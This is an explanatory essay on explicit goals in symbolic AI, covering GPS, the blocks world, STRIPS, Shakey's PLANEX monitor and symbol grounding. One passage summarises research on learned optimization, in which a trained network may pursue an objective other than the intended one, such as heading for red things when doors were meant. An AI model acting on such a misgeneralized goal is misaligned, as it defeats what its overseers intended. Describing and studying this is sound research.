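# Explicit goals in symbolic AI, from STRIPS planners to belief-desire-intention agents

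## What an explicit goal is and what can be asked of it

In artificial intelligence, an explicit goal is a data structure, stored separately from a program's procedures, that the program uses to choose its actions. It may be a logical formula, an entry in a list of commitments, the name of a task, or a function that assigns numbers to outcomes. From the late 1950s until learned systems displaced symbolic ones, researchers in symbolic AI, which builds programs out of readable symbols and rules, gave many of their systems explicit goals. A person could find the goal in the program's memory and read it. How much this helped them predict what the program would do next varied a good deal from system to system.

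Most of these programs were agents. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) repeats Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's classic definition of an agent as a computing system in some environment that acts flexibly and on its own to meet its design objectives. An agent takes in information through sensors, works out what to do, and acts.

### A table with three blocks

In a simple example, a robot arm can move three blocks, named A, B and C, one at a time. C sits on A, while A and B sit on a table. AI researchers call this sort of scene the blocks world, and they like it because it shows all the basic ideas and is small enough to keep in mind.

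A state is one complete arrangement of the blocks. Three blocks allow thirteen of them, if all that matters is what stands on what. A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of objects: On(A,B) is true when A rests directly on B. An action turns one state into another. In the starting state the arm has three possible moves: C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. (A cannot move, because C is on top of it.)

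A goal condition is a logical statement that is true in exactly those states that count as success. On(A,B) is true in three of the thirteen states, since C may be on the table, on top of A, or underneath B. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the goal condition holds, and a planner is a program that searches for a plan. It computes the states that each available move leads to, then the states reachable from those, and so on until it reaches a success state. The shortest plan here is to move C to the table and then move A onto B. Thirty blocks have more than 10^35 arrangements, so a useful planner must avoid examining nearly all of them.

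These planners descend from the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed in 1957. It used means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference, and picks an action that reduces it. On the blocks table, the difference is that A is not on B, and moving A onto B would remove it. C is in the way, so clearing A becomes a subgoal, and moving C to the table achieves that. GPS itself worked on logic problems and on the puzzle of missionaries and cannibals crossing a river. Newell's *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963) gives the sample problem of turning the formula R·(¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R. GPS set up a goal to transform one expression into the other and matched the two to find their differences. It then set up a goal to reduce one difference, looked for a relevant operator (a permitted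 rewriting step), and set up a goal to apply it. Each goal was a record of 100 to 150 words of computer memory with its place in a network of goals and subgoals, and one memory cell always held the name of the goal GPS was currently attempting.

### Wiring, training signals and stored goals

Many things behave as though they had goals without storing any. Botti uses the thermostat as an example of a very simple agent: it senses the temperature, compares it with the set point and switches the heater on or off. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1971 that people can often predict a system well by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it literally has them. By that standard, the thermostat has the goal of a warm room. Its dial holds a number that can be read and changed, but that number is only a setting. The wiring makes the device bring the room towards that temperature,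 and if an electrician reversed the switch, the same setting would drive the temperature away from it.

*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) points out that an agent may consist only of plans that its programmers wrote to bring about the right result. "Move C to the table, then move A onto B" is such a program. Its goal is specified only in the programmer's notes. If somebody moves a block and the plan fails, the program has nothing from which to make a new plan. An agent that stores the goal On(A,B) can plan again, and it can also accept a new goal from its owner or from another agent.

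When a neural network is trained by reward, the objective is in yet another place, the training set-up. Suppose a trainer writes a reward function that returns 1 when A is on B and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make moves that lead to reward more likely. The trainer can read the reward function, but the finished network need not contain it.

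Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe this as a distinction between what a system is optimized to do and what it optimizes for, if anything. Their example is a bottle cap, whose designer searched through possible tools for one that keeps water in a bottle, though the cap itself does no searching. They note that a network's output no longer depends on the training objective once training ends. The trainer could then edit or delete the reward function and, without further training, the arm would go on stacking as before.

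Good behaviour in training also doesn't show what the network has learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door happens to be red, so "go to doors" and "go to red things" earn identical scores. The difference appears only when someone puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

A trained network may still hold a goal. Hubinger and colleagues allow that training might produce a network that searches through plans by an objective of its own, and there is some evidence that networks carry information about goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer network that learned from records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world, with no labels for the subgoals. Linear classifiers recovered the current subgoal from the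 network's internal activity with an accuracy that rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a language model navigating a grid had a coarse internal map with the goal's approximate position, and that its actions were broadly consistent with the map. But recovering a subgoal half the time is far less reliable than opening a file and reading On(A,B), and the 2026 paper states that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

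Inferring goals is also difficult because the same behavior can fit several goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse in a maze, whose run could fit the goal of eating this piece of cheese, eating any cheese, or simply not being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which is a stronger claim than the example needs. A stored goal at least has a definite wording, since the programmer had to choose between On(A,B), which names block A in particular, and a formula for "some block is on B".

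### One wish in four forms

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) uses a distinction from linguistics to separate the form of a goal from its meaning. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean roughly the same thing, but the second is easier to plan from because it is easier to think of one dish than of every restaurant to avoid. Form also matters in the blocks world. Suppose a person wants block A to be on block B. A programmer could store that wish in at least four ways.

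The simplest explicit goal is a condition such as On(A,B). It specifies what must be true at the end and leaves everything else open, including which moves to make, how long to take, where C ends up, and whether A must stay on B afterwards. If A needs to stay on B, the programmer needs a richer condition. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues distinguish achievement goals, which must become true at some point, from maintenance goals, which must remain true.

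An intention is a goal or plan that the agent has committed to. Its record might contain On(A,B), the two-step plan, and a mark that the goal is active. In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' scheme, an agent adopts a goal, may suspend it to attend to something more important, and eventually drops it because it has succeeded or has come to look impossible. A person can therefore learn from the record which of several wishes the agent is acting on now, which they could not learn from the condition alone. The record may not include when the agent should give up. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, propose adding this with the form Goal(s, P, f), which means achieve condition s using the set of plans P, and fail if f becomes true. For the blocks, s is On(A,B), P holds the stacking plans, and f could be that B has fallen off the table.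 Without an f, the rule for giving up is elsewhere in the program, where someone reading the intention does not see it.

The programmer could instead store a task, stack(A,B), whose name calls up instructions for clearing both blocks and putting one on the other. The task specifies what to do but may not specify the purpose. Winikoff and colleagues call a goal procedural if it consists only of its plans, in contrast to a declarative goal, which describes the state to reach. They object that an agent with only procedural goals cannot check whether it has achieved a goal, whether the goal is impossible, or whether two goals interfere. In their example, a hungry cat plans to jump onto a chair and from there onto a table with food on it. If somebody takes the food away in the meantime, the cat can complete every step of its plan without achieving its goal.

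Tasks, however, can express some instructions that conditions on the final state cannot. "Lift B and put it back where it was" is a sensible instruction, for instance as a test of the arm. It ends in the state where it began, so no condition on the final state can distinguish carrying it out from doing nothing.

The last form is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the agent can choose the action with the highest expected number. Suppose having A on B adds 10 points and each move subtracts 1. The two-step plan scores 8 and doing nothing scores 0, so the arm carries out the plan. If each move subtracts 6 instead, the plan scores −2 and the arm stays where it is. The person would still like A on B, but the function also specifies how much effort that is worth, which the condition, the intention and the task all left open.

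The drawback is that the numbers are hard to interpret. According to Abel and Ho, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and acquires meaning only from the preferences that the numbers represent. If every score in the blocks example is doubled and increased by 3, the plan is worth 19 instead of 8 and doing nothing is worth 3 instead of 0, but the arm behaves exactly as before. Abel and Ho also cite a 2021 proof that reward functions that depend only on the most recent state cannot express every possible division of behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable.

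### Four questions

Whatever form the programmer picked, the same four questions apply to the system that results.

- Can a person read the goal?
- Does the goal govern behaviour, in the sense that the program really uses it to choose its actions?
- Does changing the goal change behaviour as intended?
- What ties the goal's words to the world?

Together they bear on a system's inspectability, which is how well a person can tell from its stored data what it is pursuing and why it acts. Grounding is the link between a symbol and the things it is about. In a robot, sensors and perception programs provide this link.

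Being able to read a program's goal does not settle most of this. A programmer who opens the memory of a blocks-world program might find the line GOAL = On(A,B). The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such labels in 1976, in a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces from a later paper by Melanie Mitchell. Researchers who name a piece of program "GOAL" or "UNDERSTAND", he argued, have assumed what they ought to show, and will probably mislead themselves before anyone else. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still finds the claim convincing.

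One test is to rename the line and look at how the program uses it. The main procedure might be a fixed routine that clears A, clears B and puts A on B, with the line there only for display. The goal would then be readable and match what the arm does, but if the programmer changed it to On(B,A), the arm would still put A on B.

Suppose instead that a real planner uses the line. The owner doesn't want C disturbed and, since C is currently on A, adds On(C,A) to the goal. The planner now moves C to the table, moves A onto B, and puts C back on A. Both conditions hold at the end, but C has moved twice, where the original plan moved it once. The goal governs the planner's behaviour, but the edit had the wrong effect because a condition on the final state cannot express "leave C alone".

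Finally, suppose the planner is sound and the goal is exactly what the owner wants, but the perception program confuses blocks B and C. It reports that B is on A and that C is on the table. The planner has the arm move "B" (really C) to the table and then place A on it. In the scheme of Winikoff and colleagues, as in most agents of this type, the program tests success against the agent's own beliefs, so On(A,B) tests as true and the program stops with A on C. Someone would have to look at the table to discover the error, because neither reading the goal nor checking the plan against it would reveal it.

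## Shakey and STRIPS, where the goal was a logical formula

From 1966 to 1972 a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, developed a mobile robot that planned its own actions. It was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder, touch-sensitive "cat whiskers" and a bar for pushing boxes. A large computer controlled it by radio. The camera shook when the cart moved, so the group called the robot Shakey.

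*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes the second and more capable version, which the group completed in 1971, as a system of five levels. The bottom level was the vehicle with its radio link. The second level consisted of low-level actions such as ROLL and TILT, and the third of intermediate-level actions such as PUSH and GO TO, which were ready-made routines with some error correction. The fourth level was a planner called STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), which chained these routines into plans. The top level was a program called PLANEX, which carried out the plans and monitored their progress.

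The goal came in at the fourth level. Raphael, Duda and colleagues give an example in *Research and Applications*, the project's report for 1970–71. A user types "USE BOX 2 TO BLOCK DOOR DPDPCLK FROM ROOM RCLK". A language program turned this into BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2), and STRIPS then looked for actions that would make the formula true. Anyone who knows that DPDPCLK is the door between the computer room and the room with the clock can read the formula and compare it with the sentence.

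### Facts, operators and what stays the same

A STRIPS problem consists of a set of facts describing the initial state, a set of operators, and a goal condition. The facts were formulas of predicate calculus, the standard logic of objects and relations. Raphael and colleagues started with 170 of them, including which rooms each door joined and where each box stood.

An operator describes an action by a precondition, which must be true before the action, and two lists of facts. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, give push(k,m,n), in which the robot pushes object k from place m to place n. Its precondition is that the robot and k are both at m. Its delete list contains those two facts, and its add list says that the robot and k are at n. If S is the set of facts before the action, the set afterwards is

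S′ = (S − delete list) ∪ add list.

The program removes what the action makes false and adds what it makes true. A plan solves the problem if the goal condition follows logically from the facts that hold after the last step.

The rule assumes that an action changes nothing except what its lists mention. This looks obvious, but it was a way around a serious difficulty. Cordell Green, also at SRI, had built a planner that worked by logical proof alone. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, an early technical note on the program, explain that Green's system needed special axioms for everything an action left alone, such as

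AT(u,x,s) → AT(u,x,goto(y,z,s)).

This means that if object u is at x in state s, it is still at x after the robot has gone from y to z. Without the axiom, the system could not conclude that a box stays put while the robot drives past it. Ten operators and ten kinds of fact could require close to a hundred such axioms, and the system might have to apply them again after every move. The problem of stating what an action does not change is called the frame problem. STRIPS avoided it by handling the update as bookkeeping outside the logic.

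Derived facts needed extra bookkeeping. Suppose the program had inferred from the positions of two boxes that they were next to each other, and stored that conclusion. When the robot pushed one box away, the operator would delete its old position but leave the stored conclusion, which would now be false. STRIPS therefore recorded the basic facts behind each derived fact, and deleted the derived fact when any of them was deleted.

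In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) call their own solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and credit Vladimir Lifschitz with a satisfactory formal semantics in 1987. On Lifschitz's account, an operator description is sound if every added formula is true after the action, and every simple fact that was true before and is not on the delete list is still true. The model may contain more complicated formulas only if they hold in all states. According to the retrospective, the planner also assumed that only one action happened at a time, that actions took no time, and that nothing changed except through the plan. The last assumption would fail if, for example, a person carried off a box.

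### From a failed proof to a plan

STRIPS used the means-ends analysis of GPS to avoid examining every reachable state, but it found differences in a new way. It used a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, to try to prove the goal, and identified differences from the point where the proof could not continue. This process was a loop with four steps.

1. Take a subgoal and try to prove it from the facts of the current state. If the proof succeeds, go to step 4.
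2. Otherwise treat the unfinished proof as the difference, and find an operator whose add list would let the proof continue.
3. Make that operator's precondition the next subgoal and go back to step 1.
4. If the main goal has just been proved, stop. If it was an operator's precondition, apply the operator and go back to step 1 in the new state.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give an example in which a robot must fetch a box. The robot is in room R1, BOX1 is in the adjacent room R2, and the goal is that some box be in R1. STRIPS cannot prove the goal from the current state, but the proof could continue if BOX1 were in R1. Pushing BOX1 through a door into R1 would add that fact. The push requires the robot and the box to be in the same room, with a door from there to R1, so this precondition becomes the subgoal. STRIPS cannot prove it either,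 because the robot is not in R2. Going through door D1 would put the robot there, and the preconditions of that action already hold. STRIPS applies it, finds that the precondition of the push now holds, applies the push, and proves the goal. The plan is to go through D1 and push the box back through it.

The formula therefore governed the planning, since STRIPS added each action to supply a fact missing from a proof of the goal or of something the goal required. Separating the proofs from the search also helped in practice. In a small test, STRIPS found a four-step plan to gather three boxes in one place. Green's planner had failed on this problem and solved only a simpler version that needed two actions.

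In the second step of the loop, the program chose an operator by its add list and ignored its delete list, so an action that supplied one missing fact could delete another that the proof needed.

### The Sussman anomaly

A well-known example of such interference is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in his doctoral research in the early 1970s. Block C is on A, and A and B are on the table, as in the earlier example. This time the goal has two parts, On(A,B) and On(B,C), so the arm must build a tower with A on top and C at the bottom.

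Two operators are enough. The first moves a clear block (one with nothing on it) from another block to the table. The second moves a clear block from the table onto another clear block.

If the planner begins with On(A,B), it moves C to the table and puts A on B. The arm then can't move B onto C without first taking A off B, which undoes On(A,B). If the planner begins with On(B,C) instead, it can put B straight onto C, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a stack of three. To free A, the arm must take B off C, which undoes On(B,C).

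A planner that finishes one subgoal before it starts the other, and then checks the whole goal again, can still reach the tower by a detour. Starting with On(A,B) takes five moves, and starting with On(B,C) takes seven. The shortest plan has three:

1. Move C to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

The first move prepares for On(A,B), the second achieves On(B,C), and the third achieves On(A,B). A planner can find this plan only by interleaving its work on the two subgoals, which most later planners could do.

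Deleting On(B,C) alone from the goal leaves a two-step plan, which moves C to the table and then A onto B. The step that moved B onto C is gone, as a reader would expect. Deleting On(A,B) instead has a less obvious result. The only move left is B onto C, and C stays on top of A. The three-step plan moved C to the table only to free A, but someone watching the arm might have wrongly thought that having C on the table was part of the goal.

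### The triangle table and its kernels

STRIPS saved more than a list of steps. It also kept the facts that it had used to prove each precondition. Fikes and colleagues arranged these in what they called a triangle table, which shows where each needed fact comes from. Here is the table for the three-step plan, with only the facts that some step or the goal uses:

| Needed for | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 | Added by step 3 |
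|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: C to the table | On(C,A), Clear(C) | | | |
| Step 2: B onto C | On(B,Table), Clear(B), Clear(C) | none | | |
| Step 3: A onto B | On(A,Table), Clear(B) | Clear(A) | none | |
| The goal | none | none | On(B,C) | On(A,B) |

Each step's column shows what that step is for. Step 1 adds Clear(A), which step 3 requires, so the arm moves C to free A. Steps 2 and 3 add conditions that the goal requires.

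The table also shows what must be true at each point for the rest of the plan to work. This set of facts is called a kernel. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, computes the kernels backwards. The last one contains the facts used to prove the goal. Each earlier kernel contains the facts that the next step needs, plus everything in the following kernel that this step will not add. For the tower, this gives:

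- **K4, the goal:** On(A,B), On(B,C).
- **K3, before step 3:** On(B,C), On(A,Table), Clear(A), Clear(B).
- **K2, before step 2:** On(A,Table), On(B,Table), Clear(A), Clear(B), Clear(C).
- **K1, before step 1:** On(C,A), On(A,Table), On(B,Table), Clear(B), Clear(C).

Step 1 puts C on the table, but K2 does not include On(C,Table) because neither the later steps nor the goal requires it. If someone set C on a fourth block, the arm could still build the tower there.

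PLANEX was an execution monitor, a program that checks during action whether the plan still leads to the goal. Making a new plan after every step would have taken too much computation, so PLANEX tested the kernels of the existing plan, starting from the goal. If K4 was true, it stopped. If not, it tested K3, and if that was true, it carried out step 3. Otherwise it went on to K2 and K1. It repeated the test after every action.

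This rule handles a range of accidents. If A slips off B onto the table at the end, K3 is true and PLANEX repeats the last step. If someone puts A on B just after step 2, K4 is true and PLANEX stops early. If someone puts A on C after step 1, no kernel is true and PLANEX has to call STRIPS for a new plan. PLANEX can give STRIPS each kernel as a goal, so STRIPS only has to find a way back to the old plan. In this case, moving A to the table makes K2 true.

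Fikes illustrates this with an imagined run in which the robot has to push three boxes together. The plan has six steps, and the robot's stored facts contain several errors. The first box is already beside the second, so once the robot has corrected its record of the box's location, PLANEX skips the push that would have brought them together. Then a door that was expected to be open is closed. No kernel is true, so STRIPS produces a five-step detour through another room, leading back to the last step of the original plan.

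All of these tests use the robot's stored facts. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson point out that the monitor treated the sensor reports as correct.

### The box-pushing experiments

Fikes and Nilsson first tested the planner on three tasks in a model of four rooms and a corridor. Pushing three boxes together took 66 seconds of computing time and four actions. All nine nodes of the search tree were on the path to the solution, so the search explored no unnecessary nodes. Going to a place in another room took 123 seconds and five actions. Turning on a light switch, which the robot could reach only by standing on a box, took 113 seconds and six actions, with 13 of 21 nodes on the path. The planner spent most of the time proving theorems. The real Shakey could neither climb boxes nor work switches, so the third task tested only the planner.

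Fikes and colleagues then gave STRIPS a way to reuse old plans. After solving a problem, it replaced the particular rooms, doors and boxes with parameters wherever the proofs allowed, and stored the result as a single large operator. They tried this on five problems in a model of seven rooms and eight doors. The times are in minutes and seconds:

| Problem | Without stored plans | With stored plans | Steps in the plan (with stored plans) |
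|---|---|---|---|
| Push two boxes together, then go next door | 3:05 | 3:05 | 4 |
| The same in other rooms, starting from next door | 9:42 | 3:54 | 6 |
| Go through a second room and a closed door into a third | 7:03 | 6:34 | 5 |
| Enter a room and push three boxes together | 14:09 | 4:37 | 6 |
| Cross to a fourth room and push together two pairs of boxes | not solved | 9:13 | 11 |

In the fourth of the five problems, using stored plans cut the search tree from 51 nodes to nine. A separate series of eight problems ended in a plan of 19 actions, which fetched three boxes from three rooms and pushed them together. But the researchers designed the five problems to show the uses of stored plans, with each problem building on those before it, so the savings are weak evidence of what stored plans would save on an arbitrary list of errands. Even among these five, the third problem became only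 slightly faster to solve. The robot could not have carried out the third and fifth plans in full, because the actions for opening and closing doors were fictitious. Without stored plans, planning time grew quickly, a difficulty that persisted in the field.

The team also tested PLANEX on the robot. In one run, Shakey was supposed to go through a second room into a third, but when it entered the second room it found a box blocking the door to the third. The stored plan had parameters in place of particular rooms and doors, so PLANEX filled them in differently and sent the robot through a fourth room without calling STRIPS again. Someone who knew the goal could have predicted the robot's destination but not its route.

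### What the goal formula left out

The light-switch plan shows one limit of stating a goal as a formula. The robot was to go to a box, climb onto it, climb off again, push it to the switch, climb on a second time and turn on the light. The first climb achieves nothing. Fikes and Nilsson attribute it to the search, which tended to follow one line of search to its end before trying others. But the goal required only that the switch be on, so the plan with the useless climb satisfied it as well as one without it. STRIPS did have some preference for efficient plans, because the cost of the actions so far was one factor in choosing which part of the search tree to work on next, but that preference was not part of the goal formula.

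PLANEX could repair this particular blunder. Once the robot is beside the box, the conditions needed for the push and the steps after it already hold, so the kernel test would skip the climbing. This helps the robot, but a person who had read the plan would expect two actions that never happen.

Side effects are a more serious omission. Raphael and colleagues planned a second task for Shakey, moving a box away from a doorway. The goal was UNBLOCKED(DMYSCLK,RMYS). Neither this formula nor the operator's add list specifies where the box should go. The goal would still be true if the box ended up in front of another door.

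PLANEX, the execution monitor, would not flag this as a failure either. A kernel contains only what the rest of the plan needs, which is a sensible design because the real state almost never matches the predicted one in every detail. Nilsson's collection gives the example of a plan for turning off a light that also leaves the robot pointing in some direction. If no later step depends on the direction, PLANEX ignores it. But PLANEX also ignores harmful effects if the rest of the plan doesn't depend on them. The owner could add a condition to the goal, such as that the second door also be unblocked, and both STRIPS and PLANEX would then account for it at the end of the plan. However, the owner would have to think of a condition for everything the robot might disturb in passing.

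The table also leaves out most of the search. It shows that the light-switch plan contains a push because the robot must stand on a box next to the switch, but not why the robot uses BOX1 when two other boxes in the same room would have worked. That choice depended on the order in which STRIPS tried its options and on the formula that ranked them. To predict which box the robot would choose next time, someone would have had to study the planner or run it.

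## How Shakey's goal words were tied to what its camera saw

STRIPS planned with stored facts such as INROOM(BOX2,RCLK), which means box 2 is in the room with the clock. PLANEX, the execution monitor, checked progress against the same store. Neither program had any other access to the boxes, so whether a finished plan had really achieved its goal depended on how facts got into the store and whether they stayed correct.

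In Nilsson's collection of project reports, experimenters enter some facts with a command called ASSERT. The initial model for the door-blocking task lists three boxes in the clock room and their coordinates, but not their colours or markings. The coordinates were therefore the main link between the name BOX2 and one particular box.

### From wheel steps to a stored fact

The model treats each room as a rectangle. The clock room runs from 18.6 to 36.8 feet in one direction and from 15.2 to 35 feet in the other. BOX2 starts inside the room, at about (26, 27). The software needed a box's position to keep track of it as things moved, and it needed the robot's own position to work out the box's position from a picture.

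Shakey calculated its position by counting the steps of its wheel motors. Each drive wheel had a stepping motor, which turns in small equal steps, and each step moved the rim of the wheel by 1/32 of an inch. A disk with fifty holes and four photocells confirmed each step before the next could begin, so the count could not miss a step. But the wheels could still slip, and the robot could be pointing slightly the wrong way. If its heading was wrong by 5 degrees, it would end a 20-foot trip about 1.7 feet to one side of its calculated position.

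So the model also stored an estimate of the error in the robot's position, which the software increased after every movement. When the estimate grew too large, a vision routine photographed a landmark, such as a door frame or a corner, and used it to recalculate the position. The new position was accurate to between 5 and 10 percent of the distance, or 6 to 12 inches at ten feet.

A routine called LOBLOC then located the box:

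1. It pointed the camera at the place on the floor where the model put the box, and took a picture.
2. It calculated from the model where the foot of the wall should appear, and erased everything above that line.
3. It divided the rest of the picture into regions of similar brightness and threw away the tiny ones.
4. It picked out the floor by its size, shape, brightness and height in the picture, and then picked the faces of the box from the regions next to the floor.
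5. It found the corners where those faces met the floor, converted them into floor coordinates, and stored the result.

LOBLOC required the robot's position relative to the walls, accurate to within about a foot, and a view of at least two of the box's lower corners. It assumed that the box stood on the floor, so it would have placed a box stacked on another too far away. It also required the box and the robot to be in the same room, so it could correct a box's coordinates but never independently tested whether the box was in the room.

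The vision routine did not recognise individual boxes either. In a room marked as unexplored, it gave whatever it found a new name. In the run where Shakey found a doorway blocked, the software named the obstacle BOX3, stored its size and position, and assumed that the robot could push it. In a room marked as known, the routine gave the new coordinates to the nearest object already in the model. If somebody had carried an extra box into the clock room, the software could have recorded that an old box had moved.

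Position errors affected some predicates more than others. The clock room is about 18 feet by 20, so a box that is a foot from its recorded position is almost always still in the recorded room. An error of that size is much more likely to change whether the box is next to another box or in front of a door.

### A room made for the camera

The project's first report, from 1966, included a ground rule against extensive research on visual pattern recognition. The group thought perception was probably one of the most important problems in designing such robots, but that existing methods would be good enough for a real environment that could challenge their control programs. Others could work on perception in the meantime.

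They then built surroundings that existing methods could handle. The objects were specially made boxes and wedges with flat sides, painted evenly in red, grey or white. The group had first used black paint for contrast, but it reflected too little light for the range-finder. Red looked dark to the camera and still reflected enough. Pale walls and evenly spaced fluorescent lights nearly eliminated shadows. The group kept the objects unmarked and chose floor tiles without visible markings. The only marking they added was a dark strip along the foot of the walls, which made the edge of the floor visible to the camera.

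Shakey's vision made mistakes even in this room. Before a trip, a routine called CLEARPATH checked the part of the picture that showed the robot's path and treated changes in brightness as signs of obstacles. When the camera pointed steeply down, it picked up the texture of the supposedly plain tiles, and the routine reported obstacles that were not there. The programmers fixed this by ignoring short changes in brightness, but shadows and reflections could still cause false alarms.

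The vision programs also came to rely more on the stored model. Raphael and colleagues reported in 1970 that the first Shakey's vision program added facts to the model without using those already there. They expected vision in the second version to serve increasingly as feedback, correcting a model that was already mostly complete. This made the job easier, because if the model placed a box in a certain spot, the program only had to find its corners. But a mistake in the model could also affect how the software interpreted the next picture.

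Simplifying vision was reasonable for a project about planning. The successful runs are evidence that the goal words matched the world in those rooms, under those lights, but they give little evidence about whether the words would match an ordinary office with chairs, bags and patterned carpets.

### How a wrong fact became a success

In the door-blocking task, the goal was BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2). A routine called BLOCK pushed the box into place and updated the model, replacing the fact that the door was unblocked with the fact that BOX2 blocked it. So at the end PLANEX tested a formula that BLOCK had written. BLOCK did get some feedback from touch sensors, which registered when a box slipped off the pushing bar, and from the camera, which could measure the box's position again when the estimated error was too large. However, the reports describe no separate look at the doorway to see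 whether anything could still get through.

Suppose the landmark routine matches the wrong corner and computes a position for the robot that is three feet off. The robot calculates every later position from that error, so it leaves BOX2 three feet to one side of where it should be, in front of a doorway five feet wide. The software still records the doorway as BLOCKED, so PLANEX evaluates the goal as true and stops. The doorway is still partly open, even if the language program translated the owner's sentence perfectly and the plan was sound.

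The monitor treated sensor reports as correct and, as Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge, did not collect more sensor data when it was unclear whether a fact was true. If the model wrongly listed the goal as false, PLANEX would waste time repeating a step or calling for a new plan. If the model wrongly listed the goal as true, the robot would stop work, and nothing further would happen to reveal the error.

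While the robot was still moving, contact with the world corrected some mistakes in its stored model. The designers of the action routines expected that acting on a false fact would often expose it, for instance when the robot bumped into a box where its model showed none. Rodney Brooks later argued that robots should not use such stored models at all.

### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) gave a general form to the worry that a program's words might have no connection to things. He defined a symbol system as tokens that a machine combines by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the tokens as being about something, but the machine makes no use of that interpretation.

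STRIPS fits this description. If a programmer replaced INROOM with P7 and BOX2 with K3 everywhere in the facts, operators and goal, STRIPS would find the same plan. The meaning "in the room" is in the head of whoever reads the formula, as Harnad says of the meanings of words in a book.

Harnad then argues that adding more symbols, whether facts or definitions, could not supply the missing meaning. He compares a purely symbolic model of the mind to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads to other entries, so the learner never reaches anything outside the dictionary. Someone who already speaks another language might still decipher it, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, but a first-language learner would have nothing to start from.

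Defenders of symbolic AI argued that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world in the right way, for example through a camera. Harnad answered that making the right connection is nearly the whole problem, since picking out the objects that a word refers to is most of what a theory of cognition has to explain.

Harnad proposes building words up from the senses. A system first forms what he calls iconic representations, which are copies of what reaches its senses and let it judge how similar two views are. It then filters these into categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish members of a category, such as horses, from everything that might be confused with them. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, which the system can combine to define others. For example, "An obstruction is a box in front of a door" would be grounded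 if "box", "door" and "in front of" were. Harnad suggests that neural networks could learn the distinguishing features.

Shakey was not a closed dictionary, because LOBLOC and the wheel counts connected its terms to real boxes. Harnad would say that the programmers made these connections and that the meaning was still theirs. That matters if the question is whether a machine can mean something by "box". An owner who wants to know whether BLOCKED is stored only when the door is blocked doesn't have to settle that question, and needs only the programmers' connections to be reliable. But Harnad's claim that picking out objects is the hard part does apply to the owner's problem. Shakey's project, for example, had to repaint its boxes to suit the range-finder.

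### Anchoring

Robotics researchers later took up the practical half of the problem. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, use "anchoring" to mean linking a symbol to the percepts that come from the object it stands for, and keeping that link up to date. A percept is a piece of sensor data that the software treats as coming from one object, such as a green patch in an image. Every robot with a symbolic planner has to do this linking. Saffiotti (2004), in *Perceptual Anchoring*, observes that earlier builders had typically solved the problem separately for each system, in ways "hidden in the code". Shakey's rule of choosing the nearest known object is an example.

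Coradeschi and Saffiotti divide the work into three operations, which are easiest to see when a planner tells a robot to go near b1, an object described as a tall green gas bottle.

- **Find** searches the image for a region that matches the description and links b1 to it. The link is a record called an anchor, which contains the bottle's position, so the movement routine has somewhere to go.
- **Track** updates the anchor from new images while the robot is moving.
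- **Reacquire** restores the link when the bottle has been out of sight, for instance behind a cupboard.

They illustrated the scheme on an unmanned aircraft that watched traffic and on a robot that moved around an office.

Anchoring improves on Shakey's method by recording the link between name and object in a form that a person can inspect. If somebody swaps a red box and a grey box while the robot is in another room, software that has only coordinates will apply each name to the wrong box. If the anchors include colour, the software can detect the mismatch when the robot returns. If both boxes are red, it needs some other difference between them or a continuous view of the swap.

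Karlsson, Bouguerra and colleagues note that in complex environments it may often be ambiguous which percept belongs to a symbol. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2001), in *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action*, extend their scheme to partial matches, where an object fits only some of its description, and to indefinite references, as in "pick up a box" when any box will do. A planner that accepts partial matches can act on an object it sees from across the room, but it will sometimes act on the wrong one.

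### Switches and tidy rooms

Grounding is arguably easier than this usually suggests. Many goals concern something that a sensor measures directly, and then the link between the goal word and the measurement is short and easy to test.

A switch is the best case for tying a stored word to the world. If a lever closes an electrical contact when it is down, the program can store On(Switch1) whenever current flows. A technician can check the link by moving the lever a few times and seeing whether the stored fact changes. Contacts can stick and wires can break, but these faults are routine to fix. Shakey's touch sensors worked much like this, since each was a small switch on the end of a spring. But a sensor registered only that the robot had touched something. The program had to infer from stored positions that the object was BOX2.

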